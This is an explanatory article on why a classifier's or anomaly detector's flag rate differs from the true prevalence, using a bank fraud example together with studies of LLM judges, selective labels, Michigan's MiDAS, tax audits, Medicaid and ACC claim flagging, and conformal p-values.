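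An analyst might want the rate in the whole population, among cases without labels, or among cases with labels, and each rate needs its own weights. For unchecked payments, each label counts (1 − q)/q times, where q is its probability of selection. In the example, the weights are 4 and 99, which gives an estimated 933 frauds among 98,050 payments, or 0.95%.

The method requires that, among payments with the same recorded details, the choice of which to label does not depend on whether they are fraudulent. If investigators acted on unrecorded tip-offs, the weights would be wrong. The overlap condition applies here too, so every kind of payment must have some chance of selection. This is one reason tax authorities audit some returns at random. If the selection probabilities are unknown, Zou and colleagues estimate them from the data, which requires a correct model of how investigators chose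 payments.

### Labels reused from elsewhere

The bank already has 100,000 labelled payments from home and can reuse them without labelling any more. The adjusted count reuses them when its t and f come from home. Two papers on language models that grade other models' answers measured the problems this can cause.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct. On the biology questions Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of that lead, in percentage points:

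| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Adjusted count, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Adjusted count, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared labels gave a result further from the truth than no correction, with confidence intervals entirely below zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3. For Mistral Large, t − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When t − f is as small as 0.09, the adjusted count greatly magnifies any mismatch between the labelled answers and the new ones. Separate labels removed the false confidence, but the adjusted count's intervals were then about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference gave the right direction, but its estimate of the lead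 was about three times too large.

Fiedler proposes checking that t − f is reasonably large and that it is about the same in both groups before trusting a corrected figure. The second check needs labels from both groups, so reusing labels saves much less work. A corrected figure can also pass this check and still be wrong. On the mathematics questions, the models had almost identical accuracy and t − f did not differ significantly between them, but using the shared labels still put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead.

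The bank's question is also about a difference, namely how much more fraud there is abroad than at home. The difference between the two flag rates is wrong by however much the classifier's net error changes between the two populations. If prevalence abroad is also 1%, the whole 10.2-point rise in the flag rate is a change in error, even though the classifier's accuracy at home was close to 99%.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found a smaller distortion of this kind. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked answers that made unsupported claims. Measured against a separate model's labels, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916 over 288 answers, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With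 so few answers per prompt, this variation was not statistically significant.

Crayton then had the reference model label 300 matched pairs of answers to two of the prompts. The scorer showed a 9.3-point rise in the share of unsupported claims with a prompt that expressed certainty. The reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried the adjusted count with separate error rates for each prompt, each estimated from 48 labelled answers. The estimated rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

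The scorer's precision also depended on how Crayton chose the answers. Under a neutral prompt, it was 67% on an earlier set of 550, chosen to include many difficult answers, and 96% on the balanced set. Difficult cases are good for finding faults, but they can't show how common the faults are. Likewise, the bank can study its strangest payments to learn what confuses the classifier, but it needs a separate random sample to estimate the fraud rate.

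### Several classifiers and twenty labels

If labels are very expensive, the bank can learn more from each one by using several classifiers. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, treat each case as a point whose coordinates are the classifiers' scores. Positives and negatives form two overlapping clouds of points. The unlabelled cases show where the clouds are, and the few labelled ones help to show which cloud is which. Expectation-maximisation fits a distribution to each cloud, which gives every unlabelled case a probability of being positive.

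With 20 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the method estimated classifier performance with 5.1 times less error than the labels alone, averaged over five tasks that included hospital records and toxic comments. Its accuracy estimates were within 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. The advantage shrank with more labels, from 5.6 times at 20 labels to 1.6 times at 100.

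For the bank, 1.5 points is not very precise. If the classifier still catches 80% of frauds, an error of that size in its accuracy moves the estimated prevalence by about 2.5 points. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 20 payments also has an 82% chance of containing no fraud.

Shanmugam and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so the 20 labelled cases would have to come from abroad. Even then, classifiers that share a shortcut could group many honest foreign customers with the fraud cases, and a handful of labels might not be enough to correct the error.

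### When reviewers make mistakes

Analysts also make mistakes, so the flag-rate equation applies to them as it does to a classifier. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and an analyst recognises every fraud but wrongly calls 2% of genuine payments fraudulent. The analyst will then label 1% + 2% × 99%, or 2.98%, of payments as fraudulent, nearly three times the true rate. Labelling more payments doesn't correct this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 2.98%. At a prevalence of 13.9%, the same analyst would report 15.6%, which is only slightly too high.

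In a stratified sample, the effect of a labelling mistake on the estimate depends on which group the payment is in. With 150 labels in each group, wrongly labelling one flagged payment as fraud adds 0.08 percentage points to the estimate. The same mistake on an unflagged payment adds 0.59 points, because each label in that group represents 587 payments. At a 2% error rate, the analyst would make about three such mistakes among the unflagged payments, adding 1.8 points. A second analyst should therefore check every unflagged payment that the first one labels as fraud.

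The bank could instead measure the analyst's error rate and subtract its effect, as the adjusted count does for a classifier. It would mix payments it knows to be genuine into the analyst's work and count how many the analyst labels as fraud. But a precise estimate takes many such payments. If the analyst wrongly labelled 5 out of 250 as fraud, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.6%, and the corrected fraud rate anywhere from 2.1% to below zero.

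Analysts who can see the classifier's flag may also defer to it. If this led them to accept 10% of the false flags, and the true prevalence abroad were 1%, they would mislabel 1,120 of every 100,000 payments as fraud and report a rate of 2.1%. Their labels would also make the classifier look more precise than it is. The bank should hide the flag and the score, and mix flagged and unflagged payments in random order so that analysts can't guess which were flagged. Crayton recommends hiding the expected result from reviewers too.

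It also helps to have two people label some of the same cases independently. In Crayton's study, two models used as raters disagreed on only 57 of 1,200 answers (4.75%), but changing seven labels out of 600 would have erased the 2.3-point difference between the two prompts. Agreement is limited evidence that the labels are correct, since two analysts who follow the same mistaken rule will agree.

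The same analysts should also label a random sample of home payments. The existing home labels may come mostly from customers' complaints, which miss frauds that nobody noticed. If analysts examine each payment from abroad closely, they may find a higher rate of fraud there even if fraud is no more common.

Some payments will stay undecided, for instance because the cardholder never answers the phone. The bank should not drop them, since people who can't be reached may differ from those who can. Instead, it can calculate the estimate twice, counting the undecided payments first as genuine and then as fraudulent. With six undecided payments among the 150 unflagged ones, the two results would be 3.5 percentage points apart, so reaching those six customers would narrow the estimate more than labelling dozens of new payments.

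## Fraud models trained on investigated cases

The bank measured its error rates at home on 100,000 payments, assuming every one was correctly labelled. Few banks have such data. Most investigate only the payments that looked suspicious to an earlier model, an employee or a customer. Researchers call the resulting labels "selective labels" because they exist only for cases that someone chose to investigate. A model trained on them learns patterns in what investigators chose to check as well as patterns in fraud, and both affect how much it flags in a new population.

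### What missing labels do to the error rates

The bank's classifier flags 990 genuine payments at home and 800 of the 1,000 frauds. If the bank investigates every flagged payment and records all others as genuine, the 200 missed frauds are counted as genuine payments that were rightly passed, and the classifier appears to have caught 800 frauds out of 800.

The table compares this with other ways of getting labels. The last column is the adjusted count for a flag rate of 12% abroad. Label shift holds throughout, so the right answer is 13.9%.

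| How the bank gets its labels at home | Measured prevalence | Measured t | Measured f | Adjusted count abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every payment correctly | 1.0% | 80% | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| Investigates every flag, counts the rest as genuine | 0.8% | 100% | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Investigates a random half of the flags, counts the rest as genuine | 0.4% | 100% | 1.4% | 10.8% |
| Investigates every flag, and customers have so far reported 50 of the 200 missed frauds | 0.85% | 94% | 1.0% | 11.8% |
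| Investigates every flag and 1,000 odd-looking unflagged payments (100 of them frauds), drops the rest | 32% | 89% | 52% | Below zero |

Counting uninvestigated payments as genuine hides frauds that the classifier missed, which makes the estimate of t too high and the adjusted count too low. The error here is two or three percentage points, which is small compared with the error that a change in f could cause.

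Dropping the uninvestigated payments is much worse. It leaves 1,890 genuine payments, most of which had looked like fraud, and the classifier flagged 990 of the 1,890. This false positive rate of 52% is higher than the overall flag rate abroad, so the correction gives an impossible answer.

A model trained only on the 1,790 flagged payments would also flag too many payments. In its training data, 45% of payments are fraudulent and hardly any are ordinary grocery purchases. Neural networks often predict close to the training base rate on inputs unlike their training data, so ordinary payments could score around 45%. A threshold of 40% would then flag most of them, both at home and abroad.

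Late confirmations cause a different problem. In the fourth row of the table, t is 94% only because most victims have not yet complained. As more of them do, the measured rate will fall towards 80%, and the classifier will seem to get worse on payments it has already scored.

Delayed fraud reports can also make the flag rate jump. Suppose a new scheme appears at home, and 500 payments a month fit its pattern, of which 300 are fraudulent. When the bank retrains its model, customers have reported only 30 of the frauds. The model therefore estimates that 6% of such payments are fraudulent instead of 60%, and with a threshold of 50% it flags none of them. Once the other reports arrive a few months later and the bank retrains again, the model flags all 500. If a tenth of the payments abroad fit the same pattern, the flag rate there rises by about ten percentage points, although nothing has changed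 abroad. So the bank should compare the date of any jump with the dates it retrained the model.

### How retraining feeds the bias back

The bank uses the model's flags to choose which payments to investigate, and the investigations supply the labels for the next model. A chance error in the first round can therefore grow in later rounds.

Suppose a bank's customers make 50,000 payments a year to electronics shops and 50,000 to travel agencies, and 1% of the payments in each group are fraudulent. The bank can investigate 1,000 payments a year. It starts with 600 from electronics shops, perhaps because of an old scandal there, and 400 from travel agencies. In both groups, 40% of investigations find a fraud. The bank records all other payments as genuine, and each year the retrained model moves 100 investigations to whichever group has the higher recorded fraud rate.

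| Year | Flags, electronics | Flags, travel | Recorded fraud rate, electronics | Recorded fraud rate, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.48% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 0.64% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 0.72% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.80% | 0% |

By the fifth year, the records show no fraud at travel agencies, although criminals still make 500 fraudulent payments there a year. The bank has little reason to notice, because its precision has been 40% throughout. If it instead divided its flags in proportion to the recorded fraud rates, the split would stay at 600 and 400 permanently, and the bias would neither grow nor shrink.

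The model now flags 2% of payments to electronics shops and none to travel agencies, which gives an overall flag rate of 1% in the bank's home population. In a new population that makes 90% of its payments to electronics shops, the flag rate would be 1.8%. Fraud is no more common in the new population, and the flag rate is higher only because of which kinds of payments the bank used to investigate.

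Investigating some payments at random would break the loop, but at a prevalence of 1% it would take many investigations. A random sample of 50 payments to travel agencies would contain no fraud about 61% of the time.

### Learning from confirmed frauds and unlabelled payments

Positive-and-unlabelled learning avoids counting uninvestigated payments as genuine. It needs only a sample of confirmed frauds and a sample of all payments, which mixes fraudulent and genuine payments in unknown proportions.

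This mixture sets an upper limit on the prevalence, π. If 80% of frauds fall in some group of payments, that group must contain at least 80% × π of all payments. So π is at most the group's share of all payments divided by its share of frauds. For the payments that the bank flags at home, this limit is 1.79%/80%, or 2.2%. For those above the stricter threshold, which catches 50% of frauds and 0.1% of genuine payments, it is 0.6%/50%, or 1.2%. The limit would equal the true prevalence, 1%, if the group contained frauds and no genuine payments.

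The method therefore has to assume that such a group exists, or that some groups come arbitrarily close to it. If one genuine customer in 200 paid exactly as fraudsters do, the lowest limit would be 1.5%, and nobody could detect the mistake from the data.

The confirmed frauds must also be typical of all frauds, which is doubtful when labels are selective. If the bank has confirmed only the frauds that its classifier caught, the same calculation gives 0.8% instead of 1%, because it estimates only how common catchable frauds are.

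Most methods of this kind also assume that the prevalence is the same in the training data and the new population. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Class prior estimation for positive-unlabeled learning when label shift occurs*, drop that assumption. Their example is a disease for which the training data date from before an epidemic and the new patients from during it. The idea works with the bank's flags:

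1. At home, the classifier flags 1.79% of payments. If the prevalence is 1%, frauds account for 80% × 1%, or 0.8 points of this.
2. The other 0.99 points are genuine payments. Genuine payments make up 99% of the total, so f is 1%. The bank has found f without labelling a single genuine payment.
3. Under label shift, t and f are the same abroad, so the flag-rate equation gives a prevalence of 13.9%.

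Mielniczuk and colleagues do this subtraction on all the features at once. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and choose the prevalence that makes the remaining negatives in the source and target data match best. They prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow. Their upper limit on the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the smallest sample size, and it is larger if positives resemble negatives or if nearly all source cases are positive. On one artificial and nine real data sets, the method did about as well as its competitors or better.

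The theory takes the prevalence at home as known, but in the experiments another positive-and-unlabelled method estimated it. The value used for this prevalence matters most when the two populations look alike. If the new payments had the same flag rate as those at home, step 3 would return whatever prevalence the bank had put into step 1. At a flag rate of 12%, the choice of confirmed frauds matters more than the prevalence at home. If the classifier had caught all of those frauds, t would look like 100% and the estimate would be 11.3%.

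### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Labels can be worse than incomplete when an organisation records its system's output as fact. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process claims for unemployment benefit. MiDAS was an automated adjudicator rather than a trained classifier in the narrow sense. It issued findings of fraud itself instead of scoring claims for people to investigate, but it still marked a share of a population as positive. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the number of people suspected of fraud soon rose to about five times the average under the old system. The agency charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount, and its fund grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year.

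Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* reported. The 93% applies only to the cases that the state had reviewed by then. A fuller review, which Charette describes, covered a slightly longer period:

| Who decided | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
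| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The gap between the two rows does not measure how much the staff helped, since the cases that reached them may already have been different.

The agency's records showed fraud until a claimant appealed. Charette writes that the notices made it almost certain that some people would accidentally admit to fraud. If anyone had trained a fraud classifier on those records, about seven in ten of its positive examples would have been false.

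The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret as a rate, because MiDAS went through claims from as far back as 2007. A six-year backlog would raise the number of findings even if the system had worked perfectly.

The cause of the errors is only partly established. The Detroit Free Press obtained agency records, and its report, which appears in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, blames a failed transfer of data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. The evidence comes from several directions:

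- In July 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a finding because of the "MiDAS system's inability to read fact-finding information".
- In another case, the agency conceded that a worker had correctly reported quitting a job before MiDAS came online. The system had accused the worker of fraud anyway.
- The state's own contractor wrote in May 2014 that the original documents for converted cases were often no longer available.
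- MiDAS could not read documents that claimants sent by post or fax, which staff scanned into a separate system. New claims could therefore go wrong too, so the transfer cannot be the whole explanation.

The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the transfer, and Charette reports that it refused to explain why MiDAS failed. There is good evidence that missing records caused many errors, but nobody has published how many of the 44,000 were due to them.

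Trained staff have decided every fraud case since August 2015. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 of the people falsely accused.

### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax authorities have the same problem as the bank, because they can audit only a few returns and prefer the ones that will bring in money. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with it by running two kinds of audit, and *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study written with IRS staff, describes the system.

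Research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line. Operational audits cover only specific issues on returns that a scoring model flags as likely to need a large correction. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap (tax owed but not paid) and to train the scoring model. It uses the operational audits for neither purpose, so its choice of targets does not feed back into the model. The drawback is that research audits include many honest taxpayers, and the IRS has come under pressure to cut these audits.

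Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both collect money and estimate the average underpayment. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the audit result for every return. Each year a program selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns. Because audits take time, it received each year's results after a delay, and it picked returns at random for the first two years.

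The obvious strategy is greedy, which means auditing the 600 returns with the highest predicted underpayment and using the model's predictions to estimate the average for everyone. They proposed an alternative, called adaptive bin sampling:

1. Predict the underpayment on each return, and group returns with similar predictions into bins.
2. Pick a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely, and then pick a return at random within it.
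3. Weight each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, as the bank would do with payments it had checked at different rates.

These are the results over 20 repetitions. Bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, both as a percentage of the true value:

| Choice of returns | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
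|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Greedy, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

Adaptive bin sampling recovered nearly as much as the greedy strategy, and its estimates were almost unbiased. But they varied so much that their typical error was 31%, compared with about 19% for the greedy strategy, counting both bias and spread. Greedy selection with 10% random audits had the smallest typical error, at about 10%. Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased methods unacceptable for many public uses. Their view is reasonable, because an agency can calculate the spread of an unbiased estimate from its own sample and reduce it with more audits. It would not know the size of the bias in a model's estimate, since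 in practice nobody has audited the whole population.

Italy does not use random audits, so its estimates depend on correcting for differences between audited and unaudited firms. *VAT Tax Gap Prediction* (Tagliaferri, Scacciatelli and Alaimo Di Loro, 2020) covers value-added tax, a tax on sales, for 2.3 million one-person firms in 2011. The revenue agency had audited 18,718 of them, or 0.82%. The audited firms declared an average turnover of €185,296, twice that of the unaudited firms.

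The researchers trained one model to predict which firms the agency would audit. They then trained a second model on the audited firms to predict true turnover, giving more weight to firms that had been unlikely to be audited. This is the reweighting described earlier for payments that investigators had chosen, and it also fails if the agency chose firms using information missing from the data.

Audited firms had hidden 23.1% of their turnover. The estimate for a sample of 64,207 audited and unaudited firms was 30.4%, which implies about 36% for the unaudited firms in the sample. The sample included every audited firm but only 2% of the others, so applying the same method to all 2.3 million firms would probably give a figure closer to 36% than to 30%.

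Investigated cases usually look worse than the population, but here they looked better, seemingly because the agency looked for large sums rather than large shares of turnover. Big firms hid more money but a smaller part of their turnover. An older statistical method gave 29.8% for the same sample, but that is weak support because the method learned from the same audits. Nobody can check either figure without a random sample of unaudited firms. Final audit results also arrive six to seven years after the tax year, so a model trained on them reflects how firms evaded tax several years ago.

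### Flags in two public programmes in 2026

In early 2026 the US state of Minnesota published the results of a search for signs of fraud in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its Department of Human Services had hired the company Optum, which used AI and specialists to draw up 183 checks, such as whether anyone had billed for more than 24 hours in a day. Optum ran the checks on $9.4 billion of past claims for 14 services that the state considered risky. The Minnesota Reformer (2026) reported that the checks flagged more than 90% of claims for autism services as not clearly matching policy.

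Most of these flags reflected vague rules. In Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), autism claims that broke a clearly stated rule came to $8.6 million, while claims that clearer rules might have stopped came to $1.05 billion. Optum said neither figure implied fraud. Published totals for the second kind of claim across all 14 services differ. The Minnesota Reformer gave $1.7 billion, but the headline of FOX 9's *DHS Audit* gives $1 billion. The Washington Examiner's *'Third-party' auditor investigating Minnesota fraud received millions in state Medicaid funds* also gives $1 billion, including $703 million for autism services.

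Optum then began checking about 100,000 new claims every two weeks, before the state paid them. In the first round the state denied just over 70, none for fraud. This is not evidence that fraud was rare. According to slides in Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, the department reviews the claims that Optum flags, aims to pay the rest, and uses what reviewers learn to update the checks. This is the same loop as in the bank example, but without random investigations to correct it. Proving fraud also takes much longer than two weeks. In October 2026 the authorities raided autism providers, and the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) reports that in ten months the department stopped payments to about 600 providers and referred them to law enforcement.

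Federal contractors do review a sample of the Medicaid claims that each state has paid, but they measure improper payments rather than fraud. They found an improper payment rate of about 2.1% in Minnesota, against 6.1% nationally, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Federal review determines rate of improper payments in Minnesota's Medicaid program* (2026). Nationally, 77% of improper Medicaid payments came from insufficient documentation, which usually does not indicate fraud, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026) explains. A single service could also have a high rate even though the rate for the whole programme is low.

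New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, had a similar experience with a language model. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read the files of people on weekly compensation for sprains, strains and bruises, and to pick out claims it might suspend. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants* (Bradley, 2026) reports that the first version flagged roughly 80%, and that staff who checked the flags found false positives. ACC changed the prompt and the selection criteria, and the third version flagged about half, but this drop is not evidence that the claimants had changed.

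When staff chose claims to review without the tool, clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15% of cases. With the tool, the share rose to 23.5%. The tool may be better at finding people who have recovered, but the procedure could also have influenced the result. ACC told staff who referred a claim to an adviser to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that the two are unrelated. ACC listed over-reliance on the tool as a risk. Since June 2026 the tool has flagged more than 2,100 claims for review, and ACC has not given a breakdown of the outcomes.

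## Why an anomaly detector's alarm rate is not an anomaly rate

Organisations without labels often use anomaly detectors, which learn what most cases look like and flag the unusual ones. Engineers call the share of cases flagged the alarm rate. In many systems, the user fixes this rate when setting up the detector, so it does not measure the share of cases that are anomalies.

### How detectors score unusualness

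An isolation forest scores a case by how easily random cuts separate it from other cases. scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the documentation page for a widely used version, describes these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the training cases, 256 by default.
2. Pick a feature at random and cut the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values.
3. Keep cutting each part in the same way, and count how many cuts it takes to isolate each case.
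4. Repeat this for 100 samples and average the counts. Anomalies need fewer cuts.

If 255 payments are below €100 and one is €9,000, about 99% of random cuts on the amount will isolate the large payment immediately.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs the case from them. After training on mostly normal cases, it reconstructs normal cases well and odd ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score.

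Neither score measures whether anything is wrong. An honest customer who buys a car by card gets a high score, and a thief who spends €40 at a time in supermarkets gets a low one.

### The setting that fixes the alarm rate

The user of an isolation forest can set its "contamination", the expected share of anomalies in the data. If it is set to 1%, the software places the threshold so that the forest flags 1% of its training cases. Trained on the bank's 100,000 home payments, the forest would flag 1,000 of them, whether the data contained no frauds or 5,000. At a setting of 12%, it would flag 12,000.

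Before version 0.22 of scikit-learn, the default alarm rate was 10%, so a detector left at that setting flagged a tenth of the data as anomalous. The current default is a fixed cut-off on the score scale. The alarm rate can now differ between data sets, but it need not match the share of real anomalies.

Other rules have the same problem, though less obviously. A common one, according to *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025), sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average score. The alarm rate then depends on the shape of the score distribution. At three standard deviations, the detector flags 0.13% of cases if the scores follow a bell curve, but 1.8%, about 14 times as many, if they follow an exponential curve, which has a longer upper tail.

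*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports an isolation forest's results over a range of contamination settings because the researchers could not justify any single value.

### A site where normal machines run hotter

Suppose a factory monitors its machines with a detector that uses temperature as its anomaly score. The training readings are normally distributed, with a mean of 60°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. The user sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, 71.6°C, so the detector flags 1% of these readings regardless of how many came from faulty machines. If 0.1% did, at least nine in ten flags would be false, and if 5% did, the detector would miss at least four in five of the faulty readings.

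The company then installs the detector at a site in a hotter climate, where healthy machines average 69°C with the same spread. The detector flags 30% of readings there, even if no machine is faulty.

That 30% also depends on what was in the home data. If 5% of the home readings had come from faulty machines running 20 degrees hotter than sound ones, the 99th percentile would have been 84.2°C, and the detector would flag only 0.1% of sound readings at the new site. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) propose a way to remove anomalies like these from the training data without knowing how many there are. Their method improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average across eight detectors and ten data sets.

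An engineer who sees a 30% alarm rate may decide to refit the threshold on the new site's own readings. The alarm rate then returns to 1%, because the threshold is now the 99th percentile there. The table shows the alarm rate at the new site for three choices of threshold, with and without real faults. Faulty machines again run 20 degrees hotter than sound ones:

| Threshold is the 99th percentile of | Alarm rate if no machine is faulty | Alarm rate if 5% of readings come from faulty machines |
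|---|---|---|
| Home readings | 30% | 33% |
| All readings at the new site | 1% | 1% |
| Readings from machines at the new site that engineers know to be sound | 1% | 5.7% |

Refitting on all the new readings removes the artefact, but it also hides faults. With 5% faulty readings, the refitted threshold rises to 93.2°C and the detector catches only a fifth of the faults. An analyst can refit by accident, because scikit-learn has a command that fits the forest and flags cases in one step. Running it on each month's data with a fixed contamination setting gives the same alarm rate every month.

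Only the last threshold gives an alarm rate close to the true rate in both columns. It requires a group of machines known from evidence other than their temperature to be sound, like the bank's negative controls. The threshold then fixes the false positive rate f at 1%, while the overall alarm rate can still rise.

*Renormaly* (2026), which adjusts image-based detectors after a shift, includes a proof that helps explain when such an adjustment can fully repair a detector. If the shift makes the same reversible change to every case, such as adding 9 degrees, the best possible trade-off between catching faults and avoiding false alarms stays the same. Random disturbance unrelated to the faults cannot improve this trade-off and may worsen it. If the sensors at the new site also added random error with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a detector with an f of 1% would catch 69% of faults instead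 of 95%.

Knowing the false alarm rate f is not enough to convert an alarm rate into an anomaly rate, because the adjusted count also needs the true positive rate t. *RankShift* (2026) tests a detector on logs from three computer systems. At a requested false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rates were 3.8% to 4.6%, but the detector caught every anomaly in one log, 76% in another and 21% in the third. In the third log, it caught 2% at a requested rate of 1% and 53% at a requested rate of 10%. If an operator of that third system saw an alarm rate of 10% at the 5% setting, the estimated share of anomalies in the log would be about 5.7% assuming the detector caught them all, but 32% using the measured t of 21%.

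### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

When anomalies are very rare, almost any false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works this out for software that watches computers for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that records 1,000,000 log entries and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the prevalence of intrusions is 2 in 100,000.

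If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches every intrusion. Its alarm rate is then 0.102%, which is 51 times the true rate of intrusions.

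Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests. All the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some systems that looked for signatures of known attacks came close to his requirements. The evidence on anomaly detectors came from a single report, and the detectors are now decades old. He acknowledged that two intrusions a day was an assumption, and that an intruder posing as a legitimate user might affect far more entries. But the arithmetic still applies wherever attacks are this rare.

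In one of the tests, the signature-based systems caught far fewer of the attacks they had not been prepared for, but their false alarm rates did not rise much. Axelsson suspected the false alarm rates changed little because the test changed the attacks but kept the same kind of harmless traffic. At a new site, the harmless traffic changes too. If that raised the false alarm rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a system that catches 70% of intrusions would go from 2.4 alarms a day to 11.4, with no more intrusions than before.

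### Conformal p-values

A newer approach replaces the raw score with a number whose meaning does not depend on the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe it as follows:

1. Collect cases known to be normal and split them in two. Train the detector on one part.
2. Score the other part, the calibration cases. Call their number n.
3. For each new case, count the calibration cases that score as at least equally unusual. Add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is the case's conformal p-value.

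With 999 calibration readings from the home factory, a new reading that is hotter than all but nine of them has a p-value of 10/1,000, or 1%.

If the new reading is normal and comes from the same population as the calibration readings, it is equally likely to be the hottest of the 1,000, the second hottest or any other. Its p-value is therefore uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%. A rule that flags p-values of 1% or less will flag 1% of normal cases, however good or bad the detector is.

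That 1% is an average over many possible calibration sets. By a formula from Bates and colleagues, the true f for one set of 999 would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. It varies much more with smaller sets. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images cannot guarantee an f of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Even a threshold at the highest of the 150 scores would have a 22% chance of being too low, and it takes 299 images to bring that chance below 5%. With four calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 20%, so a detector set to 1%, 5% or 10% never raises an alarm. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) warns against mistaking this absence of alarms for good control of false alarms.

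Because normal cases have uniform p-values, the share of anomalies can also be estimated without an alarm threshold. About half of normal cases should have p-values above 50%, and anomalies should have small ones, so the share of normal cases is roughly twice the share of p-values above 50%. If 4,800 of 10,000 new readings have p-values above 50%, about 96% are normal and 4% are anomalies. Anomalies that look ordinary make the estimated share of anomalies too low. Bates and colleagues use a version of this method, developed by the statistician John Storey, to help decide how many cases to flag.

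At the hotter site, only 3.6% of sound readings are below 60°C, the middle of the home readings, so only 3.6% of p-values are above 50%. The method therefore estimates that 7% of readings are normal and 93% are anomalies, even though no machine is faulty. This estimate is further off than the 30% alarm rate because it relies on the middle of the distribution, where a shift moves the most cases.

Bates and colleagues define an outlier as a case that does not come from the same distribution as the reference data. Every reading at the hotter site fits that definition, so in a sense the method is right. But the company wants to know how many machines are faulty.

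Shifts do not always raise the false alarm rate this much. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* reports tests on altered images, using eight calibration scores and a requested rate of 20%. The actual false alarm rate was 28% with added noise and 25% with compression, but only about 13% to 14% with changes in blur or brightness.

### Choosing how many cases to flag

Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. For m cases and a limit of 10%, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 10% × k/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. The alarm rate therefore depends on the data instead of being fixed in advance.

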